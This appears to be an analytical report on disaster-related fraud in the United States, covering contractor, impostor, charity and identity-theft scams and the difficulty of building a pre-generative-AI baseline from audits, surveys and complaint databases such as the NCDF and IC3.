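Mississippi's attorney general had investigated 1,039 home-repair fraud cases by May 2008 and made at least 89 arrests, in cases worth $3 million, or about $34,000 per arrest, according to the Magnolia Tribune's *Contractor fraud up to $3M* (2008). After the 2016 floods in Louisiana, the licensing board received nearly 300 complaints in less than a year. Its compliance director told KRVS (2017), a public radio station, that most complainants felt overcharged or had paid a contractor who had not returned to finish the work.

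### A survey of New Orleans homeowners

The most detailed evidence on contractor fraud before generative AI is LouisianaRebuilds.info's *Contractor Fraud Survey*. The website, which gave residents information about rebuilding, ran the survey in 2008 and 2009 with sociologists at Louisiana State University. They collected most answers online and went door to door in poorer parts of New Orleans. The analysis used about 700 responses, weighted to match the area's population by age, sex and race.

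In that survey, 57 percent of respondents said that a contractor had defrauded them. This figure cannot be generalized to all homeowners, because victims had more reason to take part. Lodge's newspaper article, for example, announced that the sociologists were looking for people who thought contractors had cheated them. "Fraud" also covered a wide range of complaints. Of the victims, 70 percent reported shoddy work, which may involve no deception, and 61 percent (about 35 percent of all respondents) said that the contractor took payment without doing the work.

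The sociologists also roughly estimated the total number of cases. The Better Business Bureau, a private body that handles consumer complaints, had received 2,399 complaints between January 2006 and January 2009. In the survey, 26.4 percent of victims had complained to the bureau, so the sociologists divided 2,399 by 0.264 and got more than 9,000 cases. The true number would be higher if people who answer fraud surveys are also more likely to complain, but lower if many of the complaints were about honest builders. The estimate is under 5 percent of the 200,000 damaged homes in Louisiana, although the bureau's complaints may not cover the whole state.

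The survey is more reliable on the size of losses. Among victims who gave an amount, about 41 percent had lost $10,000 or less and about a fifth had lost more than $50,000. The median loss fell between $10,001 and $30,000. 3 percent of victims had recovered their money, and 41 percent could not finish rebuilding.

Among the victims, 78 percent said the contractor came from Louisiana, 76 percent said the contractor had a state licence, and 64 percent said they had hired someone they knew or someone an acquaintance had recommended. But the director of the licensing board said in 2006 that most complaints were about unlicensed contractors from other states. Homeowners may have complained to the board mainly about outsiders, and they may have believed false claims about licences, since 39 percent of those who said the contractor had one never confirmed it. Either way, out-of-state contractors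 cannot have committed all of the fraud.

### Impostors and stolen identities

In one scam, someone posing as a FEMA employee offers to arrange an inspection for a survivor or fill in an application, then asks for a fee or for the survivor's Social Security number and bank details. FEMA charges for neither service, and GAO notes that FEMA's website has a page correcting the rumour that it does. An impostor can visit in person with a fake badge, or make the same request from another country by telephone, text or email. The scam works best while survivors are expecting to hear from FEMA.

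Fake insurance adjusters usually need more contact with the victim, but they gain access to both the claim and the payout. A court sentenced the fraudster who posed as the Albany church's adjuster to almost 20 years in prison and ordered nearly $4 million in restitution, about 19 times the sum in the Sarasota case. One well-insured victim can therefore bring a fraudster more money than dozens of homeowners. In a simpler insurance scam, someone offers a survivor immediate cash in exchange for a later insurance payment.

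A thief can use a stolen identity to claim disaster aid without meeting a survivor. The Department of Justice's *First Year Report to the Attorney General* (2006), on its Katrina fraud task force, describes a man in Washington, DC, who collected more than $100,000 this way in late 2005. He took names, birth dates and Social Security numbers mainly from a directory of lawyers, other public databases and a former job. He found addresses for the damaged homes on the internet or made them up. FEMA mailed 38 cheques to motels where he was staying and to private mailboxes he had rented with false identification. He forged the payees' signatures and deposited the cheques in accounts he had opened in other people's names.

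Walter Green, then director of the NCDF, told a 2014 conference that offenders often filed several claims under other names, sometimes a dead person's. He said in Insurance Journal that most cases involved between a few thousand and tens of thousands of dollars. In 2005 the Washington thief had to collect paper cheques. Someone who applies online and is paid by bank transfer could operate from abroad without using motels.

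### Rental and mortgage scams

Rental scams target people who need somewhere to live quickly. The scammer advertises a home that does not exist or is not for rent, declines to meet, and presses the survivor to send money before seeing the home. Survivors staying with relatives in another city may be unable to visit it. The scammer needs only a listing and a way to receive money. GAO advises survivors not to pay by wire transfer, cryptocurrency or gift card.

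Mortgage scams exploit owners who are still paying for a house they cannot live in. The scammer charges an advance fee and promises to negotiate lower payments or stop foreclosure. Some scammers tell owners to pay them instead of the lender, or persuade owners to sign over the deed. These scams should peak later than rental scams, once owners have fallen behind on payments. GAO counted federal complaints from 2023 and 2024 for five types of scam, but not for rental or mortgage scams, so there is almost no baseline for either.

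### Fake charities

The Justice Department's report describes fraudsters registering website names as soon as a disaster strikes, or slightly earlier, and setting up fake donation sites. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, 17 years before ChatGPT, a Florida man claimed in online conversations, and then on a site called AirKatrina, that he was flying medical supplies into Louisiana and evacuating sick children. In two days he received almost $40,000 from 48 people around the world, an average of about $830 each. A court sentenced him to 21 months in prison.

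Crowdfunding later made fraudulent disaster appeals easier to set up. The FBI's *Beware of Charitable Fraud Related to Mass Casualty and Disaster Events* (2025) advises donors to search for the images and stories in an appeal, because scammers often copy them from real victims. Scammers also impersonate relief agencies and celebrities, and some still collect money in person.

Fraud can also divert donations made to a real charity. Temporary workers at a Red Cross call centre in Bakersfield, California, and their associates used information about false claims to collect payments meant for Katrina survivors. Federal prosecutors charged 72 people, and 64 had pleaded guilty by September 2006. None of the donors would have known about the fraud, so donor complaints cannot measure this kind of loss.

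### When scams happen and who can run them from abroad

According to the task force, charity scams start at the onset of a disaster and last four to six weeks, while false claims for emergency aid start within a day or two and continue for several months, depending on application deadlines. The table uses these timings for those two frauds. The timing of the others is an estimate based on when survivors need housing, insurance payments or repairs.

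| Scam | Most likely period | Can someone run it from abroad? |
|---|---|---|
| Fake charity | Onset to about six weeks later | Yes |
| Aid claim in a stolen identity | First days to the application deadline | Yes, if the programme takes online claims and pays electronically |
| Impersonation of an official | While survivors wait for inspections and aid | Yes, except for home visits |
| False rental listing | First weeks and months | Yes |
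| False insurance adjuster | While insurers are settling claims | Seldom |
| Mortgage relief | After owners fall behind on payments | Yes |
| Contractor fraud | When insurance and grant money arrives, often for years | Seldom |

Contractor fraud lasts longer than other disaster scams because rebuilding takes so long. HeraldNet's *Katrina aid may tempt swindlers* reported that authorities expected more contractor fraud in Mississippi and Louisiana once billions of dollars in federal grants began to reach homeowners. *How to Protect Yourself From Disaster Scams* (Nolan and Gopal, 2026) shows a survivor of the August 2023 fire in Lahaina, Hawaii, at her stalled rebuilding project in July 2026. The risk of contractor fraud also depends on the type of disaster. Tornadoes create sudden demand for debris removal and roof repairs, which GAO says can bring an influx of unlicensed contractors.

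Aguirre and Lane found some statistical support for this pattern. In their 275 criminal cases, there were fewer arrests in the first two years after a disaster than later, and the early arrests involved less money. But the relationship between cost and time was weak once they controlled for other factors, and larger frauds may take longer to investigate. The data also did not show whether offenders worked by telephone or online, or whether they came from outside the area.

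Prosecutions are a poor measure of the share of scams that come from abroad. State officials told GAO that they were not equipped to pursue international operations and that an investigation can cost more than the victims lost. The cases that reach court are therefore more likely to involve large sums or offenders who live nearby. A baseline built from court cases would undercount small online scams, which are probably the easiest for AI to multiply.

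The types of scam have stayed much the same. After Hurricane Lowell damaged Kauaʻi in 2026, Hawaii's attorney general warned residents about fraudulent charities, dishonest contractors and people impersonating government agencies, according to Maui Now's *Department of the Attorney General warns public to be alert for scams* (2026). If AI adds anything, it is therefore more likely to increase the number or success of familiar scams than to create a new type.

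### Who loses money

Investigators and prosecutors often describe older people as the main victims. An investigator in Harrison County, Mississippi, told HeraldNet that fake contractors were "terrorizing old people". In the Sarasota case, 31 of the 37 theft counts involved victims aged 65 or over. That share partly reflects the county's unusually old population, and one offender's choice of victims is weak evidence about contractor fraud in general.

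In the New Orleans survey, age had at most a weak link to fraud losses. The sociologists measured these losses in two ways. Younger people did slightly worse on one measure, but age made no difference on the other, which the sociologists considered more reliable. Black homeowners reported more financial fraud on both measures, though the correlations were small (0.15 and 0.12). They did not report significantly more shoddy work.

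People with higher incomes reported less fraud, but most of that difference disappeared when the sociologists controlled for race, age and family circumstances. Married people with children reported less fraud even after those adjustments. Together, these characteristics accounted for only 3 to 6 percent of the variation in financial fraud and in the damage that fraud did to rebuilding, so they would hardly help predict whether a contractor had cheated a homeowner.

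The survey covered people repairing houses, so it contains little about tenants, the most likely victims of rental scams. It also had no question about the language people spoke at home. Without a scam rate for Spanish or Vietnamese speakers before 2022, researchers cannot tell whether AI translation has since exposed them to more scams.

In 2023, people over 65, Hispanic and Black Americans, and people with low incomes reported higher rates of displacement by disasters than others, according to Census data cited by Scientific American. More of them may therefore encounter scams, but scammers are not necessarily more likely to succeed with them.

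### The Census Bureau's question about scams

The Census Bureau's Household Pulse Survey, an online survey that began during the pandemic, is the closest thing to a national measure of scams on disaster survivors. Between June 25 and July 22, 2024, the bureau invited over a million households and received 70,429 responses, a weighted response rate of 6.5 percent. It estimated that disasters had displaced 3 million to 3.9 million adults in the previous year. GAO calculated that between 61.5 and 77.3 percent of these adults had encountered a possible scam within a month of the disaster.

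Those figures come from only about 900 displaced people, if displaced people made up the same share of respondents as of the population. The margin of error doesn't account for any bias from the low response rate. People who had suffered in a disaster may have been more willing to answer, or they may have been too busy rebuilding.

The 2024 survey came well after ChatGPT, but the bureau had first asked the same question in December 2022. According to *A predictive model for household displacement duration after disasters*, the bureau asked displaced people to what extent they had experienced problems in the first month after the disaster, including "offers that seemed like a scam". TribLive called the resulting figures on displacement the first of their kind. The survey has no earlier national figure.

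The survey's first answers nevertheless describe a period almost entirely before ChatGPT. Respondents in December 2022 and January 2023 reported on disasters in the previous 12 months, including Hurricane Ian. The January round alone had about 68,500 responses, according to Scientific American. Someone displaced by Ian would have been describing scam offers from October 2022, before ChatGPT was released.

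The published results do not yet allow a fair comparison. Rumbach and McTarnaghan (2023), in *More than 3 million Americans were displaced by a disaster*, averaged 12 survey rounds from December 2022 to October 2023 and found that about half of displaced people had received "some" or "a lot" of scam-like offers. GAO's 2024 figure of 69 percent appears to also include people who answered "a little", because everyone else in its calculation reported no scam offers. This difference could explain the entire increase.

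Researchers could apply the same cut-off to the public data from each round. But if two rounds each had a margin of error of 7.9 percentage points, the difference between them would have to exceed about 11 points to be statistically clear. Combining several early rounds and several later ones would help, but the number of rounds is limited. The Census Bureau ended the original design in September 2024 and began following the same households over time, according to its *About the Household Pulse Survey*.

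The wording is a more serious problem because it measures offers that people recognised as possible scams, whether or not they paid. If AI made fraudulent messages more convincing, fewer recipients might recognise them, and the measured rate could fall while losses rose.

### The Harris poll

A June 2025 poll that Harris conducted online for the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) is less useful for a baseline. AICPA's *More than One-Third of Americans Have Experienced Fraudulent Activities* (2025) reports that, of the 2,093 adults polled, 37 percent had experienced fraudulent activity after a natural disaster affected them. GAO reports from the same poll that 53 percent of adults had ever been affected by a natural disaster.

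The denominator of the 37 percent figure is unclear. If it refers to all adults, about 70 percent of those affected by a disaster had experienced fraud. If it refers only to people affected by a disaster, about 20 percent of all adults had experienced fraud. A researcher would need the original tables before using either number.

The poll also asked about experiences over a person's whole life, so a respondent could have been describing Katrina or a storm in 2025. The 37 percent figure therefore cannot serve as a rate for any particular disaster or period. The poll's categories included price gouging, and the participants were not a random sample of the population. Identity theft was the most common experience, at 14 percent, and contractor fraud the least common, at 8 percent, but GAO warns against using the poll to compare types of scam.

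### Evidence from other countries

Comparable figures from outside the United States are scarce. Donors in Australia encountered fake fundraisers during the 2019–20 bushfires, before generative AI, but these examples do not show how many people paid or how much they lost.

The evidence on crime as a whole is better for Japan. Aguirre and Lane cite an analysis of official statistics by Abe and colleagues that found no significant increase in crime after the 2011 earthquake and tsunami. Scams could still have risen, because donation fraud is a small part of all recorded crime and could double without noticeably changing the total. Donors who never discover the deception also do not report it.

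## How disaster fraud is counted and what the counts miss

Researchers can count disaster fraud by auditing a random sample of payments, adding up complaints, surveying people who lived through a disaster or counting prosecutions. These methods cover different frauds and produce very different totals. By autumn 2013, federal prosecutors had indicted 1,463 people for fraud related to Hurricanes Katrina, Rita and Wilma in 2005, and the public had made about 31,400 complaints. Both figures come from slides by the National Center for Disaster Fraud (NCDF), the complaint centre that the US Justice Department ran from 2005 to 2026. GAO's random audit implies about 400,000 invalid payments after Katrina and Rita alone.

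| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Which way it errs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random audit | A random sample of one programme's payments | A rate of invalid payments with a margin of error | Too high as a fraud rate, because it includes honest mistakes; too low where a thief used a real survivor's details |
| Complaint database | Reports from victims, neighbours and officials | Counts by date and type | Usually too low, because many victims never report; mistaken and duplicate reports push the other way |
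| Victim survey | Answers from people who agree to take part | The share who say they met a scam or lost money to one | Too high if victims are keener to answer; too low if people did not recognise the scam |
| Prosecutions | Cases that prosecutors chose to bring | Detailed accounts of methods and losses | Far too low, and weighted towards large frauds with offenders whom police can find |

### Audits, surveys and prosecutions

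Random audits cannot cover scams on survivors and donors because there is no list of those payments to sample. Small audits also detect only large changes. If GAO repeated its 250-payment Katrina audit after a new hurricane, the rates of invalid payments in the two audits would have to differ by more than 6 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant. If AI raised the rate by a quarter, from 16 to 20 percent, the comparison would probably not detect it.

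Surveys reach victims who never reported the fraud, but they reveal little about fraud against relief programmes, because survivors usually learn of a false claim only when it blocks a genuine one.

Prosecutions cover only a small share of disaster fraud. The Washington Times (2017) cited a government estimate that FEMA paid about $500 million to 134,000 ineligible people after Katrina. The 1,463 indictments amount to at most one for every 90 of those people, though many of them may have made honest mistakes. The number of defendants levelled off early. Claims Journal reported that prosecutors had charged 1,360 people by September 2010, so the next three years added only about 100.

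Most of those cases involved attempts to get aid from FEMA or the American Red Cross. Scams that target survivors are less likely to reach a criminal court. Officials told GAO that lower courts often handle them as civil or administrative matters, so a count of criminal cases would miss those cases.

AI could raise or lower the number of prosecutions. Federal officials told GAO that they struggle to identify scammers who use fake profiles, fake websites and synthetic identities (invented people, often with some real details). If AI makes such disguises easier to create, fraud could rise while prosecutions fall. Better detection would increase prosecutions. In August 2026 the Justice Department announced a National Fraud Detection Center, where prosecutors and analysts from several agencies will look for fraud on federal programmes, according to the SBA Office of Inspector General (2026).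 Prosecutions for false aid claims might therefore increase even if the number of false claims stayed the same.

### The NCDF's complaints from 2005 to 2026

The NCDF began in September 2005 as the Hurricane Katrina Fraud Task Force and took its later name in early 2008. Its complaints are the longest American record of fraud reports tied to particular disasters. People complained by telephone, email, fax or post, and call-centre staff entered the complaints in a database. Analysts then checked other agencies' records for cases that already involved the same people. Investigators referred each complaint to an agency or, if it contained too little information, marked it for no further action.

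The count falls at each step from contact to complaint to referral. By autumn 2013 the call centre had logged 83,735 calls and written messages, and the complaint total was 61,291. Investigators had referred 44,805 of those complaints (73 percent) and set aside the other 16,486. Comparing contacts in one year with referrals in another would show a fall of almost half even if neither count had changed.

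The Justice Department did not publish yearly complaint totals, but officials gave running totals at various dates. These come from Claims Journal (September 2010), the NCDF's slides (October 2013), Insurance Journal (October 2016), The Washington Times (September 2017), an archived copy of the Justice Department's *National Center for Disaster Fraud (NCDF)* page (January 2019), and the Justice Department's *About The National Center for Disaster Fraud* (the final total). The last column shows the number of complaints added since the previous date, divided by the time between the two dates.

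| Date of total | Complaints since 2005 | Added since previous total | Approximate yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2010 | over 39,000 | 39,000 | 7,800 |
| October 2013 | 61,291 | 22,300 | 7,000 |
| October 2016 | over 68,000 | 6,700 | 2,300 |
| September 2017 | over 70,000 | 2,000 | 2,100 |
| January 2019 | over 92,000 | 22,000 | 16,600 |
| March 2026 (closure) | over 220,000 | 128,000 | 17,700 |

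Most of the totals are rounded, which matters most for the short period from October 2016 to September 2017. The low rate in those years is still believable, because the centre received 177 complaints in October 2013, a month with no new catastrophe, which is a rate of about 2,100 a year.

A few disasters account for most of the complaints in the early years. By the end of October 2013, Katrina had produced 30,110 complaints, 49 percent of the total, and the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill had produced 12,198, or 20 percent. Hurricane Sandy, which struck in October 2012, had produced 1,388. The oil spill may have produced more than half of the complaints received between September 2010 and October 2013. A study of hurricane fraud that used the yearly totals without separating the disasters would therefore have included thousands of complaints about an oil company's compensation fund.

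Officials also could not predict how many complaints would come in. In October 2016 the centre's director, Walter Green, expected thousands about Hurricane Matthew within weeks, but the total for all disasters rose by only about 2,000 over the next eleven months.

### The jump after the 2017 hurricanes

Complaints arrived about eight times as fast between September 2017 and January 2019 as in the year before. By mid-September 2017 the centre had received 400 complaints about Hurricanes Harvey and Irma. Its acting director, Corey Amundson, said that many concerned attempts to defraud FEMA. Others described people who posed as FEMA employees and demanded money or personal information, fake charities, and suspicious advertisements for inspectors. The centre received about 22,000 more complaints between then and January 2019. The archived page lists no disaster later than 2016, so officials may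 have written its total some months before January 2019, in which case complaints arrived even faster.

Several things could explain the rise in the total. Harvey, Irma and Maria brought a very large number of aid applications, and the storms of 2018 added more. Identity thieves may have become more active, or survivors may have become more likely to report them. The 2013 slides divide complaints by disaster, but the 2019 page gives only the total, so it doesn't show how much each cause contributed.

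This jump shows the risk of using the series to measure AI uplift. It came almost four years before ChatGPT and was far larger than any effect researchers would expect from a new writing tool. If the same eightfold rise had begun in September 2023, many people would have attributed it to AI. A baseline from 2013 to 2017 would have supported that conclusion, because counts in those years were unusually low.

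### How much of the later rise came from Covid-19

Most of the complaints after January 2019 were probably about the pandemic, although their yearly rate looks like a continuation of the rate after the 2017 hurricanes. In March 2020 the deputy attorney general told the NCDF to take reports of coronavirus fraud. By October it had received more than 76,000 tips, according to the Justice Department's *Department Of Justice Is Combatting COVID-19 Fraud*. That is more than the number of complaints it received in its first twelve years.

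If the final total includes those tips, Covid-19 accounts for at least 59 percent of the 128,000 complaints added after January 2019. That leaves at most 52,000 for all other disasters, or about 7,200 a year, slightly below the 2005 to 2010 rate. The actual number is smaller because pandemic complaints continued after October 2020. If there were another 30,000 of these, the rate for other disasters would fall to about 3,000 a year.

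The published totals leave some doubt about whether the Justice Department included the Covid-19 tips in the 220,000. In December 2020 the department put the centre's total at "over 100,000", although 92,000 complaints plus 76,000 Covid-19 tips would have made 168,000. The page may have been out of date, or officials may have counted the tips separately. If they also left the tips out of the 220,000, complaints about other disasters would have continued at close to their 2017–19 pace for seven more years. An outdated page is the simpler explanation, but a researcher would need the records to be sure.

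The pandemic also changed how people complained. The January 2019 page listed an email address for complaints, but a web form had replaced it by December 2020, according to that month's page. A form can attract people who would not have sent an email and put off others, so complaints from before and after the change may not be comparable, even for similar disasters.

Another official figure conflicts with the whole series. When the Justice Department closed the centre, it said that the NCDF had processed "more than a million complaints" since its founding, over four times the number on the centre's own page. The larger number may include calls to other agencies' hotlines, since in 2013 the centre's staff also answered fraud lines for the FBI and the inspectors general of several departments. The department does not explain the difference. The total of 220,000 is the better choice for the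 series because it is consistent with the earlier totals. Using the million for the last entry would raise the yearly rate of complaints after January 2019 from 17,700 to about 126,000.

### What the complaint categories contain

GAO's May 2026 report has the most recent breakdown of NCDF complaints by type. For 2023 and 2024 it counted 2,167 complaints of identity theft, 120 about contractors and home repair, 90 about insurance, 68 about people impersonating government officials and 63 about charities. GAO left out Covid-19 complaints. It also counted only complaints that the centre had referred to another agency, because it reasoned that these probably contained enough detail to act on.

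The five numbers add up to 2,508, but the number of complaints may be lower because staff could put one complaint in several categories. For example, a complaint about a stolen identity used for an insurance claim might count under both identity theft and insurance. The true number is between 2,167, if every complaint in the smaller categories was also an identity theft complaint, and 2,508, if none overlapped.

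The number of scams among the complaints is much less certain. The NCDF did not define its categories precisely, and staff used their own discretion. "Identity theft" could mean either a scam or the use of details stolen in a data breach. If every identity theft complaint came from a data breach and the other categories overlapped as much as possible, only 120 complaints would describe scams. If no categories overlapped and every identity theft began with a deceived survivor, 2,508 would. Any scams that staff filed under "other fraud" or "cybercrime" would add to either figure.

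Many contractor fraud complaints go to agencies other than the NCDF. The NCDF's 120 referred complaints cover the whole country for two years, while Louisiana's licensing board alone received nearly 300 after the 2016 floods. Someone whose builder has disappeared is more likely to call the state board or the police than a federal disaster hotline, so the NCDF's small count does not mean that contractor fraud is rare.

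The NCDF's categories also make it hard to compare one disaster with another. The 2013 slides list the types of fraud in complaints about Hurricane Sandy, including 1,746 under "FEMA", 50 under "identity", 21 under "contractor" and 2 under "insurance". All the categories total 2,258, but the same slides give only 1,403 Sandy complaints. Placing some complaints in more than one category cannot fully explain the difference, because the FEMA count alone is larger than the number of complaints. Staff may have counted separate allegations within a complaint, but the slides give no explanation.

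Identity theft makes up 2 percent of the Sandy list and 86 percent of GAO's. Much of the difference is because GAO selected only categories relevant to scams on individuals, so its list has no equivalent of the "FEMA" category, which made up most of the Sandy list. Among the three categories that both lists share (identity, contractor and insurance), identity theft rises from 68 percent to 91 percent. That smaller rise could reflect the growth of organised identity theft during the pandemic, but it is uncertain because it rests on only 73 entries for Sandy and the GAO figures cover only referred complaints.

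Common definitions would prevent some of these problems. In April 2025, GAO recommended that the FBI lead a government-wide strategy against scams, including a common definition. The FBI agreed that a single definition would help in principle, but pointed out that agencies work under different laws. Federal Trade Commission (FTC) officials said they already had established methods for tracking complaints. GAO still considered the recommendation necessary in May 2026.

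### What ended when the centre closed

The Justice Department closed the NCDF on March 31, 2026. According to the department's *Closing the National Center for Disaster Fraud* (2026), its Criminal Division concluded after a 2023 programme review that taking complaints centrally was no longer the most effective way to pursue disaster fraud. Many partner agencies had their own hotlines, and investigators could now find large schemes through data analysis. The closure saves more than $600,000 a year.

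The argument is reasonable for prosecutors looking for large frauds on federal programmes, which payment data will reveal better than telephone tips will. It is weaker for scams on survivors, because no agency has a record of the deposit a homeowner paid to a fake roofer unless someone reports it.

People can still report disaster fraud, but there is no longer a common count of complaints. The Justice Department now lists separate contacts, including the inspectors general of several departments, the FTC, the postal inspectors, the FBI and state attorneys general. Louisiana State University, which operated the NCDF's hotline, still answers calls for more than ten federal agencies. The NCDF recorded which disaster each complaint concerned, which most other federal databases do not. According to the Justice Department's *Mission* page for the centre, its investigators also looked for national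 trends and for offenders working in several places.

Researchers cannot recreate the old total by adding up the agencies' figures. By autumn 2013 the NCDF had referred 44,805 complaints, but it had made at least 51,031 referrals to its ten most frequent recipients alone, because some complaints went to more than one agency. Doing so in 2013 would have overstated the total by at least 14 percent. Now that victims have to choose an agency themselves, some will report the same fraud to several and others will give up after reaching the wrong one.

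The NCDF's old complaints would be valuable for a pre-AI baseline because researchers could reclassify them using consistent definitions. Neither the closing announcement nor the closure page mentions what will happen to them. GAO's analysis shows that officials could search the database by year, type and disaster, so usable records existed at least until shortly before the closure. Researchers would probably have to request them from the Justice Department.

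Researchers have less time to use the FTC's consumer complaints. According to PolicyRisk's *FTC Updates Privacy Records Notice for Accuracy*, which summarizes a notice that took effect in June 2026, the commission generally destroys a complaint entry when it is five years old, unless a lawsuit requires it to keep the entry. Under that rule, the oldest entries left in December 2026 date from December 2021, which leaves less than a year of complaints from before ChatGPT. Entries made just after Hurricane Ian will begin to disappear in autumn 2027. The commission's published totals will survive, but researchers cannot search them for mentions of a hurricane.

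### A false trend in charity fraud

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) collects reports of online crime, including fraud by fake charities. In January 2025 the FBI announced that IC3 had received more than 4,500 complaints in 2024 about fraudulent charities, crowdfunding accounts and disaster relief campaigns, with about $96 million in losses. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* lists 662 complaints and $7,907,609 in losses under "Charity".

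Treated as one series, these figures show an 85 percent fall in complaints and a 92 percent fall in losses within a year:

$$1 - \frac{662}{4500} \approx 0.85, \qquad 1 - \frac{7.9}{96} \approx 0.92.$$

A journalist could write that charity scams had collapsed, and a researcher could conclude that AI had not helped scammers or that AI filters had stopped them.

The two figures measure different things. The 2024 figure combines fake charities, crowdfunding accounts and disaster relief campaigns, and it appeared in a public warning rather than in IC3's regular table of crime types. The 2025 figure covers one crime type. The annual report marks charity with an asterisk for 2023 and 2024, and a footnote states that IC3 did not capture the category in those years. The FBI does not describe how it arrived at the 4,500. Staff may have searched the text of complaints that IC3 had filed under other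 crime types, such as non-payment or confidence fraud. If so, similar complaints from 2025 would still be filed under those types rather than "Charity".

Other IC3 figures make a real collapse in charity fraud unlikely. Total reported losses rose 26 percent in 2025 to $20.9 billion. Complaints about government impersonation, which scammers also use after disasters, rose from 17,367 to 32,424. Charity fraud could have fallen while those other figures rose, but a change of definition is a simpler explanation.

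The asterisks can also create the opposite error. Software that reads missing values as zero would show charity fraud rising from zero to 662 complaints in 2025, just as AI agents came into wider use. The FBI would have to apply the same search to both years' complaints to produce a real trend. Even that trend would cover more than disasters, since the January 2025 warning also concerned appeals after terrorist attacks and wars.

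### Why victims do not report

GAO attributes under-reporting to shame, fear of being judged, doubt that a report will help, not knowing where to report, and the time it takes. The doubt is often justified, since prosecutors decline many small cases. A homeowner who has lost a $2,000 deposit and is living in a motel may reasonably spend the day looking for another builder instead of filing a report.

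Complaint data also depend on whether victims realise they were deceived and on whether, when and where they choose to report it, as the Congressional Research Service's *Tabulating COVID-19-Related Fraud and Financial Loss* (2021) points out. The victim of a rental scam may find out on arriving at a house that somebody else occupies, but donors to a fake charity may never find out.

Few studies have measured how often victims report disaster fraud. In New Orleans, 26.4 percent of fraud victims complained to the Better Business Bureau, a private organization rather than a government agency. That rate is probably high for disaster fraud in general, because many of these victims had lost over $10,000.

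The national figures suggest a much larger gap. The Census Bureau's 2024 survey implies that 1.9 million to 2.7 million displaced adults encountered a possible scam within a month of a disaster. GAO's counts from the NCDF, the country's main disaster complaint database, come to about 1,250 complaints a year, or one for every 1,500 to 2,200 of those adults. The ratio shows that the database contained only a small part of survivors' experience with possible scams, but it is not a reporting rate, because most people who receive a suspicious offer probably lose nothing and GAO counted only referred complaints in five categories.

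Under-reporting would do little harm to comparisons over time if it stayed constant. Let $V$ be the number of frauds, $r$ the share that people report, and $C$ the number of complaints, so that $C = rV$. Between two periods,

$$\frac{C_2}{C_1} = \frac{r_2}{r_1} \times \frac{V_2}{V_1}.$$

When few victims report fraud, a small change in the reporting rate can look like a substantial change in fraud. If the rate rises from 5 to 6 percent, for example, complaints grow by 20 percent even though the number of frauds has not changed.

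Generative AI may change the reporting rate. Chatbots can tell victims where to complain and write the complaint for them, and Liang and colleagues found that many consumers already used such tools for financial complaints. That would raise the number of complaints even if fraud did not increase. More convincing fakes would lower the reporting rate if fewer victims recognised them. A fall in complaints after the NCDF closed would also be weak evidence that fraud had declined.

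Complaint totals also rose sharply before generative AI. IC3 received 467,361 complaints in 2019 and 791,790 in 2020, an increase of 69 percent. Only about 28,500 of the 2020 complaints concerned Covid-19, and without them the increase is still 63 percent. People may have encountered more online fraud while they stayed at home, or become more willing to report it, but the totals alone cannot distinguish between the two.

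Even for a single event, the number of complaints varies by agency. By October 2020 the NCDF had more than 76,000 tips about Covid-19 fraud and IC3 had more than 20,000. The FTC had 411,661 complaints by late March 2021, but only 226,023 of them were reports of fraud, and 42 percent of those involved a loss. A researcher who used one of these measures for the pandemic and a different one for the next disaster could find a large rise or fall even if the amount of fraud had not changed.

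Surveys could measure the reporting rate directly by asking people who lost money whether they complained and to whom, as the New Orleans sociologists did. If researchers asked the same question after each major disaster, they could divide the complaint total by the current reporting rate. For the years before ChatGPT they would have to rely on people's memories, which become less reliable every year.

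## Adjusting for the size of a disaster and measuring ordinary variation

A raw count of complaints mostly reflects how many people a disaster affected. Complaints to the NCDF arrived about eight times as fast after September 2017 as in the year before. The largest disaster of that earlier year was probably Hurricane Matthew, which brought about 196,000 applicants for FEMA aid, according to GAO (2020). FEMA (2017) reported that nearly five million households registered in 2017. Registrations therefore grew about 25-fold, much more than complaints did. The comparison is rough because smaller disasters also brought applicants in the earlier year, but the growth in applicants alone could explain the jump in complaints.

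Officials sometimes compare raw counts. In September 2017 the NCDF's acting director, Corey Amundson, said that complaints about Harvey and Irma were running at about the level seen immediately after Katrina, according to Gant News. There were eventually about 3.6 million applicants after Harvey and Irma, compared with 2.5 million applications after Katrina and Rita. If the number of complaints was the same, the rate per applicant was about 30 percent lower in 2017.

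### Choosing an exposure

An exposure, the denominator of a fraud rate, should measure the opportunities for the particular fraud, so different frauds need different ones.

| Fraud | Possible exposure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| False aid claims | Aid applicants | The total includes the false applicants |
| Inflated aid claims | Dollars paid | Payments change with the rules and with the severity of damage |
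| Contractor fraud | Damaged homes | FEMA's repair records leave out many insured homes |
| Fake charities | Donations for that disaster | No single body records them all |
| Fake inspectors | Applicants multiplied by days spent waiting for an inspection | Some applicants never need an inspection |

Aid records can undercount damaged homes. After the California wildfires of 2017 and 2018, FEMA paid for repairs to 1,577 homes and helped replace another 1,253, but a third of the applicants it considered for household aid got no decision because of their insurance. Dividing contractor complaints by FEMA's repair grants would give a very high rate for these fires, because the denominator would leave out homeowners who had insurance money to spend.

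Fake inspectors have more time to operate when real inspections are slow. Applicants waited an average of 10 days for a first inspection after the 2016 Louisiana floods, compared with 51 days in Puerto Rico after Hurricanes Irma and Maria. Puerto Rico had about six times as many applicants as Louisiana, but about 30 times as many applicant-days of waiting.

Local population is a poor measure of exposure for most of these frauds. Most complaints about Harvey and Irma came from the affected areas, but Gant News reported that others came from as far away as California and Massachusetts. A thief can apply for aid in the name of someone who has never been near the storm, and donors to a fake charity can live anywhere.

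Using aid applicants as the exposure creates a different problem, because AI could increase the number of applicants as well as the fraud. Suppose a storm brings 100,000 genuine applicants and 10,000 false ones, so that 9.1 percent are false. If AI quadruples the false applications to 40,000, their share rises to 28.6 percent, only 3.1 times as high. An exposure that fraudsters cannot change, such as the number of homes that engineers or aerial surveys find damaged, would not understate the increase in this way.

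### How the choice can reverse a ranking

The Justice Department gave separate complaint totals for Harvey and Irma on September 29, 2017, as reported in WINK News' *Naples woman believes someone used her identity for FEMA assistance* (2017). The table divides each total by each of two GAO measures of exposure.

| | Harvey | Irma (Florida and Georgia) |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints by September 29, 2017 | over 850 | over 700 |
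| Aid applicants | 891,000 | 2.7 million |
| Aid paid to households | $1.66 billion | $1.03 billion |
| Complaints per 1,000 applicants | 0.95 | 0.26 |
| Complaints per $1 million paid | 0.51 | 0.68 |

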